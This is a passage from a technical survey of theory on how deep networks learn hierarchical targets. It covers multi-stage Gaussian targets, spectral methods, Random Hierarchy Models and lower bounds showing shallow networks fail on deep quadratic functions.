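### Targets with more stages

The construction extends to any number of stages. Each stage's features fall into separate blocks, and each block produces one feature at the next stage. Suppose d = 10,000 and the stages have 100, 10 and 1 features, with cubic polynomials at both nonlinear steps. The 100 linear features form 10 blocks of 10, each block gives one feature, and those 10 features combine into a single number, which is the input to g.

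By the counting argument, a network needs about d^1.5 examples (one million) to find the 100 directions, d^1.75 (10 million) to learn the 10 features, and d^0.75 (1,000) to learn the last feature. The last feature has degree nine in the inputs, so a kernel method would need more than d⁹ (10³⁶) examples.

Adding a fourth layer of weights helps less here than adding the third, because a three-layer network that has found the 10 features has only those 10 left to combine. With the 10 million examples it has already used, it can fit any polynomial in those features up to degree seven.

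Dandi and colleagues proved only one step of this process. Their second theorem assumes that the network has perfectly recovered all the features up to the next-to-last stage. One preconditioned gradient step then recovers the last feature, using about as many examples as the counting argument gives. The proof requires separate blocks, which keep the features at each stage independent. They also show that the features stay close enough to Gaussian from one stage to the next.

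Two gaps remain before this becomes a theorem about training a deep network. Errors left by one layer might grow as they pass through later layers. An intermediate layer also has to learn many features at once (10 in this example), whereas the proof for the second layer covers only one. With several features, neurons could all converge on the same mixture, a difficulty that Fu and colleagues had to address for three-layer networks.

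Targets with more stages can also be harder to start learning. Dandi and colleagues define a compositional information exponent, the lowest degree at which the label correlates with products of the features at a given stage. For the basic target, its value at the linear features is the information exponent of g times that of P. If both are two, the label does not correlate with the hidden directions below degree four, and the amplification in the first stage no longer works. Three such steps would give an exponent of eight. The theorem excludes, for example, y = sign(h₁h₂h₃), whose label is uncorrelated with each feature and with every product of two. Dandi and colleagues believe, but did not prove, that reusing examples would relax the theorem's requirement, as it does for two-layer networks.

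### Layerwise and joint training in simulations

The simulations used the tanh example with the feature h multiplied by three, which makes the target steeper and leaves more of it for the third layer to learn. Dandi and colleagues say only that the input dimension was rather low. They took the median over 20 runs and tuned the regularization separately for each number of examples.

Kernel regression did not beat random guessing until it had about d²/2 examples, one for each coefficient of a quadratic function. Its error then leveled off at that of the best quadratic approximation. The two-layer network began to learn near d^1.5 examples, and its error fell below this level. Its error did not fall below that of the best degree-four approximation, which is the limit the counting argument gives at d² examples.

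The three-layer network also began to learn near d^1.5 examples, and its error fell below the two-layer limit. Dandi and colleagues found similar errors whether they trained the layers in order or jointly, as is standard. In both cases, the first layer's overlap with W and the second layer's overlap with h rose near d^1.5 examples. With d^1.2 examples, both overlaps stayed at the level of random weights throughout training.

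The layerwise runs simplified the procedure in the theorem by replacing the preconditioned step with many ordinary gradient steps on one batch. Dandi and colleagues also tested restarting the later layers and using new examples for each layer, and found that neither made a substantial difference. The schedule in the theorem therefore seems to be needed mostly for the proof.

The comparison with two-layer networks has two weaknesses. Those networks had only a twenty-fifth as many hidden neurons as the first layer of the three-layer network, so some of the measured gap may come from width. The three-layer network also beat the best degree-four approximation, and width can't explain that result because the limit holds for any width. The second weakness is that the experiments stopped near d² examples, so they could not test whether two-layer networks fail to improve until they have d³.

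### Finding the features with eigenvectors

Depth can help even when the number of features stays the same. In lecture slides on the work, Dandi and colleagues give an example with d inputs and about d quadratic features. There are about d²/2 independent quadratic functions of d inputs, so these features span only a small part of the space of quadratic functions. A layer that finds this part greatly reduces the number of candidate functions, even though it outputs about as many numbers as it receives.

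*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a target of this kind. The target has m = d^ε intermediate features, each a random polynomial of degree k in all d inputs. A second feature, h, is a random quadratic function of those m features, and the label is g(h). When k = 2 and g(h) = h, the target is a quadratic function of quadratic functions, so it has degree four. A kernel method therefore needs about d⁴ examples, which is 100 million at d = 100.

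Tabanelli and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a sequence of matrix calculations, which are easier to analyze.

It first turns each input into a list φ of all 5,050 basic quadratic functions of the inputs: the products x_i x_j and the shifted squares x_i² − 1, scaled to have variance one. It then averages over the training examples to form the matrix

C = average of y·(φφᵀ − I),

where y is the label and I is the identity matrix. For a candidate feature v·φ, where v is a list of 5,050 coefficients of length one, the number vᵀCv is the average of y·((v·φ)² − 1). It is far from zero if the label tends to be high, or tends to be low, when the feature is large in either direction. If the feature has nothing to do with the label, the number is close to zero.

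The method keeps the 10 eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues, because these are the candidates with the strongest relationship of this kind, and computes the corresponding features for every example. It may recover mixtures of the true features, which is harmless because a quadratic function of the features is also a quadratic function of their mixtures.

The same calculation then runs on the 10 recovered features. The matrix has only 10 rows and 10 columns, and it directly gives an estimate of the second quadratic function. Finally, a one-dimensional kernel regression fits g.

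The number of examples needed depends on when the informative eigenvalues of C stand out from the noise. The second quadratic function spreads its weight over m features, so these eigenvalues have size about 1/√m, which is 0.3 for 10 features. Random fluctuations produce eigenvalues of size about √(d^k/n). With 5,050 quadratic functions, that is 0.22 for 100,000 examples and 0.07 for a million. The informative eigenvalues stand out once n is well above d^k · m = d^(k+ε), which here is d^2.5, or 100,000. This is a thousandth of the kernel's requirement. Counting the unknowns gives a similar figure, since 10 quadratic functions have 50,500 coefficients. The 10 × 10 matrix needs only about d^(2ε) examples, or 100.

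This calculation is related to gradient descent. Tabanelli and colleagues considered a network that takes φ as input and starts from very small weights. Its early gradient steps repeatedly multiply the first-layer weights by C plus a multiple of the identity. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is a standard way to find its leading eigenvectors. The matrix C2, formed from the recovered features, likewise determines the first update of the next layer. Whether the connection can be made rigorous for the whole of training is an open question.

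### A separation that depends on a conjecture

The November 2026 version of the paper does not prove that the method succeeds. One theorem shows that C contains the right signal. If someone who knew the true features looked only at the part of C that involves them, that part would be close to a multiple of the second quadratic function. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the relative error is

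√(d^(k+ε)/n) + m^1.5/√d + 1/√m.

The first term gives the count d^(k+ε). The second vanishes for large d only if m³ is much smaller than d, which is why the proof requires ε below 1/3. At d = 10,000 with 10 features, the last two terms are each about 0.3, so the theorem's large-d limit is not yet a close approximation at this size.

The method still has to find the true features among the eigenvectors of C, and some unrelated direction could in principle have an eigenvalue just as large. The argument above treats the entries of φ as independent Gaussian numbers, but they are only uncorrelated, not independent, because they all come from the same 100 inputs. The approximation is good for features that combine many inputs in a balanced way, but not for one such as x₁² − 1, which depends on a single input. Tabanelli and colleagues conjecture that the top eigenvectors nevertheless recover the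 true features.

The paper's second theorem covers the 10 × 10 step, but it uses the true features in place of the estimated ones. The result for deeper targets has the same kind of gap, since both proofs cover one stage and assume that the stage before it was perfect. The advantage of d^(k+ε) over d⁴ is therefore conditional on that assumption. The d⁴ is a limit on kernel methods, and the paper proves no lower bound for two-layer networks on this target.

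The experiments support the conjecture, although they used ε = 1/2, which the proof does not cover. With d between 80 and 140, √d features and g(h) = h, the error and the overlap with the true features both changed near d^2.5 examples, which is about 57,000 at d = 80 and 232,000 at d = 140. At d = 100 with a million examples, 10 eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, matching the number of features. The transition also appeared when g was tanh or a shifted ReLU. Tabanelli and colleagues report that the eigenvectors aligned with the true features even when there were as many features as inputs.

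For cubic features (k = 3), the size of the matrix limited the experiments to d between 50 and 70. At d = 70 there are 59,640 cubic functions, but d³ is 343,000, so the formula d^(k+ε) overstates the requirement about sixfold. Tabanelli and colleagues used the exact count for their predictions, and the transitions occurred near the predicted values.

### Replacing the known polynomials with a random layer

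Unlike a network, the spectral method is given the polynomials used to build the target. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. Their procedure passes the input through a wide layer of random neurons, forms the label-weighted matrix from their outputs, and keeps the leading eigenvectors. It then sends the resulting features through another random layer and repeats. They derive this procedure as an approximation to the early training of a network whose layers train one at a time, with each layer starting from much smaller weights than the one before.

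They tested it on the same two-stage target with quadratic features, a tanh outer function and d between 80 and 140. With 20,000 to 50,000 random neurons in the first layer, the error again dropped when the number of examples was near d^2.5. The method therefore works without being given the form of the features, at least in these dimensions.

The September 2026 version of this paper states that the procedure provably recovers the hidden features with d^(k+ε) examples. The November paper by Tabanelli and colleagues, which shares three authors with it, still treats recovery as a conjecture for the closely related method with exact polynomials. The more cautious statement seems safer to rely on.

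Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues also compared their procedure with Recursive Feature Machines, which learn features with kernels. A Recursive Feature Machine fits a kernel method to the labels, measures which inputs or features the fitted function is most sensitive to, gives those more weight, and fits again. The sensitivities contain no information unless the first fit predicts better than guessing. On the target with two quadratic stages, that suggests the method needs about d⁴ examples, so adapting the kernel in this way would not help. The spectral procedure identifies features related to the label before fitting a predictor, so it can find them when no good prediction is yet possible.

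The procedure still needs a low-degree signal at every stage. Its matrix detects features whose squares or pairwise products correlate with the label. If the label depends on the features only through products of four, the matrix contains almost no information about them. A higher-order version would have to search four-index arrays instead, which can be much harder computationally.

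## How do deep networks learn data built from a tree of hidden symbols?

For Gaussian targets with many stages, the proofs so far cover only one stage at a time. Researchers have made more progress on another kind of artificial data, in which random rules expand a label in stages into a sequence of symbols. In experiments, deep networks learn every stage of this data from relatively few examples, and a proof from June 2026 covers all the stages together.

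### Expanding a label into a sequence

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), which generates each example from the top down. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, further rules replace each of these with s new symbols, and the process continues for L levels. The symbols at the last level are the input, so its length is d = s^L. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely replacements. All examples share one set of randomly drawn rules.

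Here is a small instance with two labels, red and blue, and L = s = m = 2. Capital letters are hidden symbols and lower-case letters form the input.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| red | PQ or RP |
| blue | QP or RR |
| P | ab or ac |
| Q | ba or cc |
| R | ca or bb |

We can generate a red example by replacing red with PQ, then P with ac and Q with ba, which gives the input acba. Each label has two possible replacements, and so does each of the two hidden symbols that replace it, so each label has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different inputs. The learner receives acba and the label red, but not the hidden symbols or the rules.

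The pairs ab and ac are synonyms because both come from P, so swapping one for the other never changes the label. In the RHM, no group of symbols can come from two different hidden symbols, so the input determines the whole tree above it. A learner that knew all the synonyms could turn acba into PQ and then look up the label.

The label depends on every position in the input, so the task is not a multi-index model. The label is not a smooth function of the input either, since changing the first letter of caac to b turns RP into QP and changes the label from red to blue.

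### Which networks learn the tree

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained networks of different depths on many random instances. All the networks were wide enough to fit their training data, and the researchers scaled the weights so that the networks learned features.

They tested two-layer fully connected networks on trees with L = s = 2, where the number of labels and the number of rules per symbol both equaled the vocabulary size v. Every string of four symbols is then a possible input, so there are v⁴ inputs. Even to bring the error down to 70 percent of what random guessing gives, the networks needed a number of examples that grew in proportion to v⁴, so they had to train on a sizeable share of all possible inputs.

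Deep convolutional networks did much better. Each had L convolutional layers, whose filters covered s neighboring symbols without overlap, and an output layer. The layers therefore lined up with the levels of the tree. To reduce the error to a tenth of that of random guessing, these networks needed about

n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of labels. The vocabulary size made no difference. Fully connected networks with more layers than the tree has levels, whose architecture contains no information about the tree, needed about 2^L times as many examples when s = 2.

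For m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, m^L is 64, while the usual estimate of the number of examples shallow networks need, m^(s^L), is 65,536. A fair comparison has to include the labels, as the table does for four labels and a vocabulary of four symbols.

| Levels L | Input length | Deep convolutional network, n_c · m^L | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
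| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 4.3 billion |

Each new level of the tree multiplies the number of examples a deep network needs by four and squares the number of possible inputs. Since L = log d / log s, m^L equals d^(log m / log s), which is d² here. The number of examples a deep network needs therefore grows as a fixed power of the input length d, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d.

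Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also found that depth alone was not enough. They tested convolutional networks whose structure matched the tree but which stayed in the lazy regime, using the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network. With few examples, these did about as well as networks that learned features, because the kernel can also use correlations between neighboring symbols and the label. But their error never approached zero, even when the training set contained nearly all the possible inputs.

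The two-layer networks failed even though they could learn features, so the RHM is a fair test of depth. But the researchers measured both failures only on trees with two levels, where they compared two layers with three and the gap was only a factor of v. The claim that two-layer networks need exponentially more examples as inputs get longer is an extrapolation.

### Finding synonyms by counting

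In the small instance, suppose someone collects many examples and records how often the label is red for each pair of letters in the first half of the input. The label is always red for ab and ac, never red for ba and cc, and red half the time for ca and bb. These frequencies sort the six pairs into the correct three groups. Synonyms must have equal frequencies because the choice between a hidden symbol's replacements is random and independent of the label.

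In larger trees the frequencies differ only slightly from one group to another, and a small training set can hide the differences. For example, with ten labels, ten symbols per vocabulary, ten rules per symbol, s = 2 and L = 3, 1,000 sequences of rule choices lead from a given label to a pair at a given position. There are 100 possible pairs, so each gets about ten of these routes. Because the rules are random, the number varies from one label to another by about √10, or 30 percent, and this variation reveals the synonyms.

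In a training set of n examples, a given pair appears at that position together with a given label about n/1,000 times. Chance makes this count vary by about its square root. The relative noise falls to 30 percent when the count reaches ten, which takes 10,000 examples. In general, the relative size of the signal is √(mv/m^L) and that of the noise is √(n_c·mv/n), so the two are equal at n = n_c · m^L. The deep networks needed this many examples in the experiments. Each extra level multiplies the number of routes by m, which evens out the frequencies and weakens the signal.

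Once a layer has grouped the synonyms, the input shrinks from s^L symbols to s^(L−1). The next layer then has to learn a tree with one fewer level, which takes only 1/m as many examples. The bottom level needs the most examples, so a training set large enough to learn it is large enough for all the others.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues worked out the first gradient step for a two-layer network that receives a single group of s symbols and has a separate input for every possible group. The step changes the weight for each group by a random mixture of terms, one per label. Each term is the difference between how often the group occurs with that label and how often it would by chance. As the training set grows, the changes for synonyms become equal, so the network responds to them the same way.

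To check whether trained deep networks do the same, the researchers replaced every group in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. In the second layer of the convolutional networks, this ratio fell from about one to about zero at n_c · m^L examples, the same training-set size at which the test error fell. On a tree with three levels, the second layer became insensitive to swaps of input synonyms, and the third layer also became insensitive to swaps one level higher. This insensitivity appeared at the same training-set size for all levels. The first layer generally cannot become insensitive to synonym swaps, because a weighted sum of the inputs cannot give the same value to several arbitrary groups.

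The researchers also removed the signal by choosing rules that made every group equally common under every label. The tree and the network stayed the same, but deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs. Hierarchical structure therefore doesn't help these networks if the parts on their own carry no information about the label.

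### A proof that covers every level

The formula n_c · m^L comes from approximations for large m, and the analysis of gradient descent covers one step on one group. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a convolutional network with L layers can learn an entire RHM from m^((1+o(1))L) examples, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the input gets longer.

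Each filter covers the s symbols that come from one hidden symbol, so the network's designer needs to know s but not the rules. A layer first passes these symbols through fixed random sines and cosines. It then multiplies the result by a trainable matrix and rescales the output so that its entries sum to one.

Training proceeds one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. At each stage, gradient descent trains one matrix on new examples to predict the label from the leftmost group at that level, while the layers below stay frozen. This makes each stage a convex problem, as in the three-layer proofs. Training on the leftmost group is enough because the same rules apply at every position, so the network can use the trained filter everywhere.

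In the small instance, the first layer predicts the label from two letters. The best prediction for ab and ac is the vector (1, 0), a probability of one for red and zero for blue. For ba and cc it is (0, 1), and for ca and bb it is (½, ½). These vectors take the place of P, Q and R. For the input acba, the next layer receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), from which it can learn the rules for red and blue. The network does not need to recover the hidden symbols themselves, as long as synonyms have the same vector and pairs that are not synonyms have different ones.

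With a finite training set, the vectors are slightly wrong, and their errors could grow from layer to layer. The random sines and cosines prevent this by making the similarity between two vectors at distance r about exp(−r²/2σ²), where the designer sets σ. Suppose the vectors for different hidden symbols are at least 0.1 apart, those for synonyms are within 0.001 of each other, and σ = 0.02. The similarity is then at least about 0.999 between synonyms and at most 0.000004 between different symbols. The layer above therefore treats synonyms as the same input and different symbols as unrelated, almost as if it had received the exact hidden symbols.

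The accuracy a layer must reach depends mainly on how far apart its vectors are, and only logarithmically on the accuracy the layer above must reach. The requirements therefore do not become extreme near the bottom of a deep network.

The same distances determine how many examples are needed. At l levels below the label, the vectors for different hidden symbols differ by about m^(−l/2), and estimating probabilities to that accuracy takes about m^l examples. For m = 4 and L = 3, ignoring the other factors, the bottom, middle and top layers need about 64, 16 and 4 examples, so the bottom layer accounts for most of the total.

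### Three conditions for building a deep learner from shallow ones

Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe their strategy as shallow-to-deep chaining. They prove that a single layer can learn its part of the task and then show that the layers work in sequence. They give three informal conditions for this to succeed:

1. The output must correlate with the lower-level parts. Otherwise the bottom layer has nothing to learn from, because the layers above it are still untrained. The version of the RHM without correlations violates this condition.
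2. The signal that reaches a lower layer must be clean. When the layer fits the label, it must not absorb structure that belongs to higher levels, because layerwise training never returns to correct it. In the RHM, the only remaining variation among inputs with the same group of hidden symbols is the choice of synonyms below it, which is unrelated to the label. This condition would hold almost automatically if training revealed the hidden symbols.
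3. The lower-level features must be at least weakly identifiable. In the RHM, different hidden symbols must lead to different label frequencies, so that a layer which fits the frequencies also separates the symbols.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues regard the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and they also apply them to a hierarchy of Boolean functions.

The theorem assumes that every possible group is reasonably common and that the distances between vectors are about as large as the counting argument predicts. For random rules, Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that the distances are large enough when m, v and s grow like log d and the number of levels grows like log d / log log d. They also adjusted the random rules so that every symbol was equally common in the first position of a group.

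The proof gives no useful estimate for small trees. In the example with ten labels, ten symbols, ten rules per symbol, s = 2 and L = 3, m^L is 1,000 and the bound also contains the factor v²m²sL, which is 60,000. The bound is therefore at least 60 million examples, out of only 100 million possible inputs. The formula that fitted the experiments gives 10,000 examples.

The theorem proves only half of the claimed advantage of depth. The claim that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples still rests on a heuristic argument and on experiments with two-layer networks. Ren, Dandi and colleagues called the separation a conjecture in June 2026, and no proof of the shallow half seems to have appeared since. They note that Elchanan Mossel proved in 2016 that a class of deep algorithms can recover the label efficiently on similar trees when a class of shallow ones cannot, but his result does not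 cover neural networks trained by gradient descent. The lower bound of Ren, Wang and Lee does cover networks of constant depth, but for a different task, a hierarchy of products of ±1 inputs.

### Blank symbols and small shifts

Parts of a photograph can move slightly without changing what it shows. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this property to the RHM by scattering blanks among the symbols. Each symbol sits at a random position in a small block with s₀ blanks, and a blank expands only into more blanks. With s = 2, one blank per symbol and three levels, only eight of the input's 64 positions contain information.

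Tomasini and Wyart compared convolutional networks with locally connected networks, which have filters of the same size but learn separate weights for each position. The convolutional networks needed about (s₀ + 1)²·n_c·m^L examples, while the locally connected networks needed about (s₀ + 1)^L·n_c·m^L, times a further factor that grows with L. With one blank per symbol, the blanks multiply the number of examples needed by four for a convolutional network of any depth. For a locally connected network, they multiply it by eight on a tree with three levels and by 64 on a tree with six.

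A weight used at only one position receives a symbol in only one of every (s₀ + 1)^L examples, so it needs that many times more data to detect the same correlation. A shared filter combines evidence from many positions. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the number of examples it needs grows as the square of s₀ + 1. Both formulas are fits to simulations, and the fit for locally connected networks relied mainly on trees with two and three levels.

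Blanks can also make a task easier, because an input of fixed length has fewer symbols to decode when more of it is blank. For m = 4 and s = 2, the formula for locally connected networks implies that cutting the share of informative positions to a quarter cuts the number of examples needed to an eighth.

The same counting mechanism lets a network become insensitive to shifts. Shifted copies of a pair come from the same hidden symbol as the original, so they have the same correlation with the label, and a layer can group them with the synonyms. In the experiments, networks stopped responding to shifts and to synonym swaps at the same training-set size. This was true of fully connected networks, standard image architectures, and networks matched to the tree.

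### Learning the tree by predicting symbols

Language models learn from unlabeled sequences by predicting some symbols from others. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of an RHM sequence from the rest. The last symbol serves as the label, but it is closer in the tree to some parts of the sequence than to others. The squared correlation between two symbols falls by a factor of m for every link on the path between them, so the network can learn synonyms first in the groups closest to the last symbol.

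The researchers compared convolutional networks whose structure matches the tree with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In a transformer, every position can use information from every other. For trees with four levels, s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, their formulas give the following numbers of examples, up to constant factors.

| Context the network can interpret | Transformer | Convolutional network |
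|---|---|---|
| last 4 symbols | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| last 8 symbols | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| all 16 symbols | 350,000 | 22,000 |

Each further stage multiplies the number of training examples the transformer needs by m², and the number the convolutional network needs by m. The transformer has to identify synonyms in distant parts of the sequence from their weak correlation with the last symbol, and each stage lengthens the path between them by one link up the tree and one link down. The convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so the synonyms it has found near the end of the sequence apply at every position. It has already converted the distant context into hidden symbols, which leaves only the extra link up from the last symbol.

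In the simulations, the error of both architectures fell in steps as the networks learned to use longer contexts, and the overall rates agreed with the formulas for several values of m and v. With the parameters in the table, the transformer's excess error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, and the convolutional network's falls as one over the number of examples. Reducing the excess error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much data for the transformer and ten times as much for the convolutional network.

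Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues then tested locally connected networks, which have local filters but no shared weights, to find out which of the two caused the difference. These networks kept up with the convolutional ones for the first two steps but then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that shared weights were responsible. Shared weights matter less when the network predicts the label of an ordinary RHM, probably because every group is equally far from the label and no position is easier to learn first.

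The transformers in these experiments were simplified, with only attention layers, while the convolutional networks had the correct tree built in. The comparison does not show that transformers cannot represent the solution. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that deep transformers can predict the next word in any language that rewriting rules generate in a fixed number of levels, but it does not show that training finds such a transformer.

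The number of examples needed also depends on what the network has to predict. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied methods in which a network predicts its own internal representations instead of the visible symbols. Once the network has found the hidden symbols at one level, it uses them as both the context and the target. The path between context and target is then three links long at every level, so the signal does not weaken toward the top of the tree.

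Korchinski and colleagues proved that a clustering algorithm of this kind recovers every hidden level except the label from about v·m³ sequences, however many levels there are. For v = 16 and m = 4, that is about 1,000 sequences. Predicting visible symbols takes about v·m^(L+1) sequences for L levels, which is 16,000 for four levels and four million for eight. The proof assumes that the groups are about equally common and that the hidden symbols have clearly different contexts. In simulations, a network of stacked modules trained by gradient descent followed nearly the same scaling as the clustering algorithm.

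Unlabeled sequences are useless if the rules allow every possible string, as in many of the original experiments with labels. The sequences are then completely random, and only the labels contain information about the tree.

The results above also assume that a group of symbols can have only one source. Natural language is often ambiguous. For example, "saw" can be a noun or a verb, and the reader has to decide from the context. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) designed grammars with an adjustable amount of ambiguity. They proposed that networks resolve the ambiguity by using correlations at larger scales, and their experiments with deep convolutional networks and transformers supported this.

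## Is there proof that more than a few layers are needed?

For tree-structured data, theorists have proved that deep networks succeed, but they still only conjecture that shallow networks fail. Ren, Wang and Lee proved both claims in July 2026 for a different hierarchy, made of products of bits. Their shallow methods are networks whose depth stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, while their deep network gains one layer each time d doubles. Allen-Zhu and Li had already proved that deep networks can learn hierarchies of quadratic functions, but without a matching lower bound for networks of several layers. Ren, Wang and Lee's lower bound assumes smooth neurons and small weights, and the assumption of small weights is essential.

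### Products of pairs, fours and eights

The target is the weighted sum of pair, fourfold and larger products from the first section, known as a deep quadratic function. Its inputs are d random bits, each +1 or −1. For eight bits, it is

f(x) = [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ] / √3.

The seven products form three levels. The coefficient is 0.29 for each pair, 0.41 for each fourfold product and 0.58 for the eightfold product. The products are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of their squared coefficients, and each level contributes a third of it. The general definition allows any pairing at each level, and the learner does not know the pairings.

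With d = 1,024, there are ten levels and 1,023 products, from 512 products of two bits up to one product of all the bits. Each level accounts for a tenth of the variance. The products of 32 or more bits occupy six levels, so a learner that misses them leaves 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

### Hierarchical staircase functions

Ren and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn a larger class, the hierarchical staircase functions. Any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The test for membership in the class starts with the single bits as the available products. Each round adds every product that appears in the function and equals a product of at most D available ones. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ equals x₁x₃, because a bit squared is one. The function is a hierarchical staircase with local degree D if the rounds eventually reach all its products.

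The deep quadratic function on eight bits has local degree two and takes three rounds. If the function contained only the eightfold product, no pair would become available and the process would stop immediately. Each step in an ordinary staircase such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ adds one bit, but here the number of bits can double every round, so ten rounds can reach a product of 1,024 bits.

The class also includes addressing functions, which take k address bits and 2^k data bits and return the data bit stored at the given address. When such a function is written as a sum of products, each data bit appears alone and multiplied by every subset of the address bits, so the learner can add the address bits one at a time. Decision trees that test each input at most once are also in the class.

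### Finding the products one layer at a time

The learning algorithm follows the same rounds. It is an instance of the shallow-to-deep chaining that Ren, Dandi and colleagues applied to tree data. Each layer receives the original bits and the features that the previous layer kept, and it has one trainable weight for every product of at most D of these numbers. Training a layer takes four steps:

1. Draw new examples and set all the layer's weights to zero.
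2. Go through the products in a fixed order. For each one, run gradient descent on its weight alone, so that the weighted sum of products fits the label as well as possible.
3. Reset the weight to zero if it ends up below a threshold.
4. Pass the surviving products to the next layer, each multiplied by its weight.

A product that is not part of the target is uncorrelated with the label, so its weight stays near zero and the threshold removes it. With eight bits, the first layer tries 28 pairs and keeps x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈. The second layer has 12 numbers to combine, so it tries 66 pairs. It keeps (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and (x₅x₆)(x₇x₈) and drops products such as (x₁x₂)(x₅x₆). The third layer multiplies the two products that the second layer kept.

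The second layer can also produce x₁x₂ twice, once as a feature from the first layer and once by multiplying x₁ and x₂ again. Training the weights one at a time removes the duplicate, because the first copy fits the whole coefficient and leaves nothing for the second to fit. If the duplicates remained, two copies of each pair could produce four copies of each four-variable product and sixteen of the eight-variable product.

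At d = 1,024, each layer has at most 2,047 numbers to combine, the 1,024 bits and up to 1,023 features. They form about 2.1 million candidate pairs per layer, compared with 2^1024 possible products of bits, a number with 309 digits. The algorithm tests a large product only after it has found the parts.

This procedure is further from ordinary training than the layerwise schedules in earlier sections. The layers multiply features directly, and the designer must supply the local degree, a limit on the number of products in the target and a lower bound on their coefficients. But the trained network can be converted into one with ordinary weighted sums and smooth activation functions, with two more layers. For deep quadratic functions, the converted network's weights meet the same kind of size limit that the lower-bound result imposes on shallow networks.

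### A polynomial of high degree

The number of examples is polynomial in d, but the polynomial is steep. Let M be the number of candidates per layer, m the number of products in the target, κ the smallest coefficient and ε the allowed error. For local degree two, each layer needs at least on the order of

M² · log M / (κ⁶ · min(ε²/m, κ⁶))

examples. For a deep quadratic function, M is about 2d² and κ² is 2/(d log₂ d). For a fixed error, κ⁶ is the smaller term in the minimum, so the bound becomes

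d¹⁰ · (log₂ d)⁶ / 16,

times a further logarithm. At d = 1,024, this is about 10³⁶ examples per layer if the unstated constant is one.

The algorithm probably needs far fewer examples than the proof requires. In the first layer, the correlation of an irrelevant product with the label differs from zero by about 1/√n after n examples. Among 2.1 million candidates, the largest of these chance correlations is about 5.5/√n. The smallest true coefficient is 0.014, so the chance correlations fall below half of it at about 620,000 examples. This rough estimate grows only slightly faster than d. The proof requires so many more examples partly because it adds up the worst possible errors over all M candidates. Another reason is that each layer passes its features on multiplied by their small weights, which makes products of them even smaller and magnifies the noise when the next layer fits them.

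Even with d¹⁰ examples, a kernel method would learn only products of up to about ten bits because of the degree limit. At d = 1,024, these cover three of the ten levels.

### Why small weights keep a shallow network simple

Ren and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of networks with a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons polynomial in d. For large enough d, every such network, however it was trained, has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on any deep quadratic function. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.

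The proof shows that such a network is almost a low-degree polynomial. A polynomial of degree p in the bits is a weighted sum of products of at most p bits, and these are uncorrelated with all larger products. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √d bits or more. A polynomial of degree below √d cannot account for any of that variance, so its root-mean-square error is at least 0.58.

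If a neuron's weight vector w has length one, its input w·x is typically about one in size and rarely exceeds a few multiples of √(log d). On such a short interval, a polynomial can closely match a smooth activation function such as tanh, and the degree it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Replacing every neuron with its polynomial turns the whole network into a polynomial whose degree is the product of the layers' degrees.

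A polynomial can grow enormously outside its interval, and later layers amplify the error. The intervals must therefore be wide enough that inputs fall outside them extremely rarely, but wider intervals require polynomials of higher degree. Ren and colleagues choose the interval for the last layer first and then work backward, making each earlier interval wide enough to offset the amplification by the layers after it. The total degree is then a power of log d, which is much smaller than √d when d is large.

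The argument does not work for ReLU networks. A polynomial that approximates a ReLU's kink to within ε needs a degree of about 1/ε, instead of log(1/ε). The proof requires errors smaller than 1/√width, so the degree would exceed √d. Ren and colleagues therefore require smooth activation functions, such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU.

The theorem also gives no information about inputs of ordinary size. With all constants set to one, the bound on the degree is (ln d)¹² for a two-layer network, which falls below √d only when d exceeds about 10⁴⁹. For three layers, the bound is (ln d)⁶⁰, and d has to exceed 10³⁴⁸. The true degrees may be far smaller than these bounds.

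### The same target in two layers

The other condition limits the norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a two-layer network, the limit must be smaller than d^(1/512), and for deeper networks the exponent is even smaller. Any constant limit is allowed once d is large enough, but a limit of 2 requires d above 2⁵¹².

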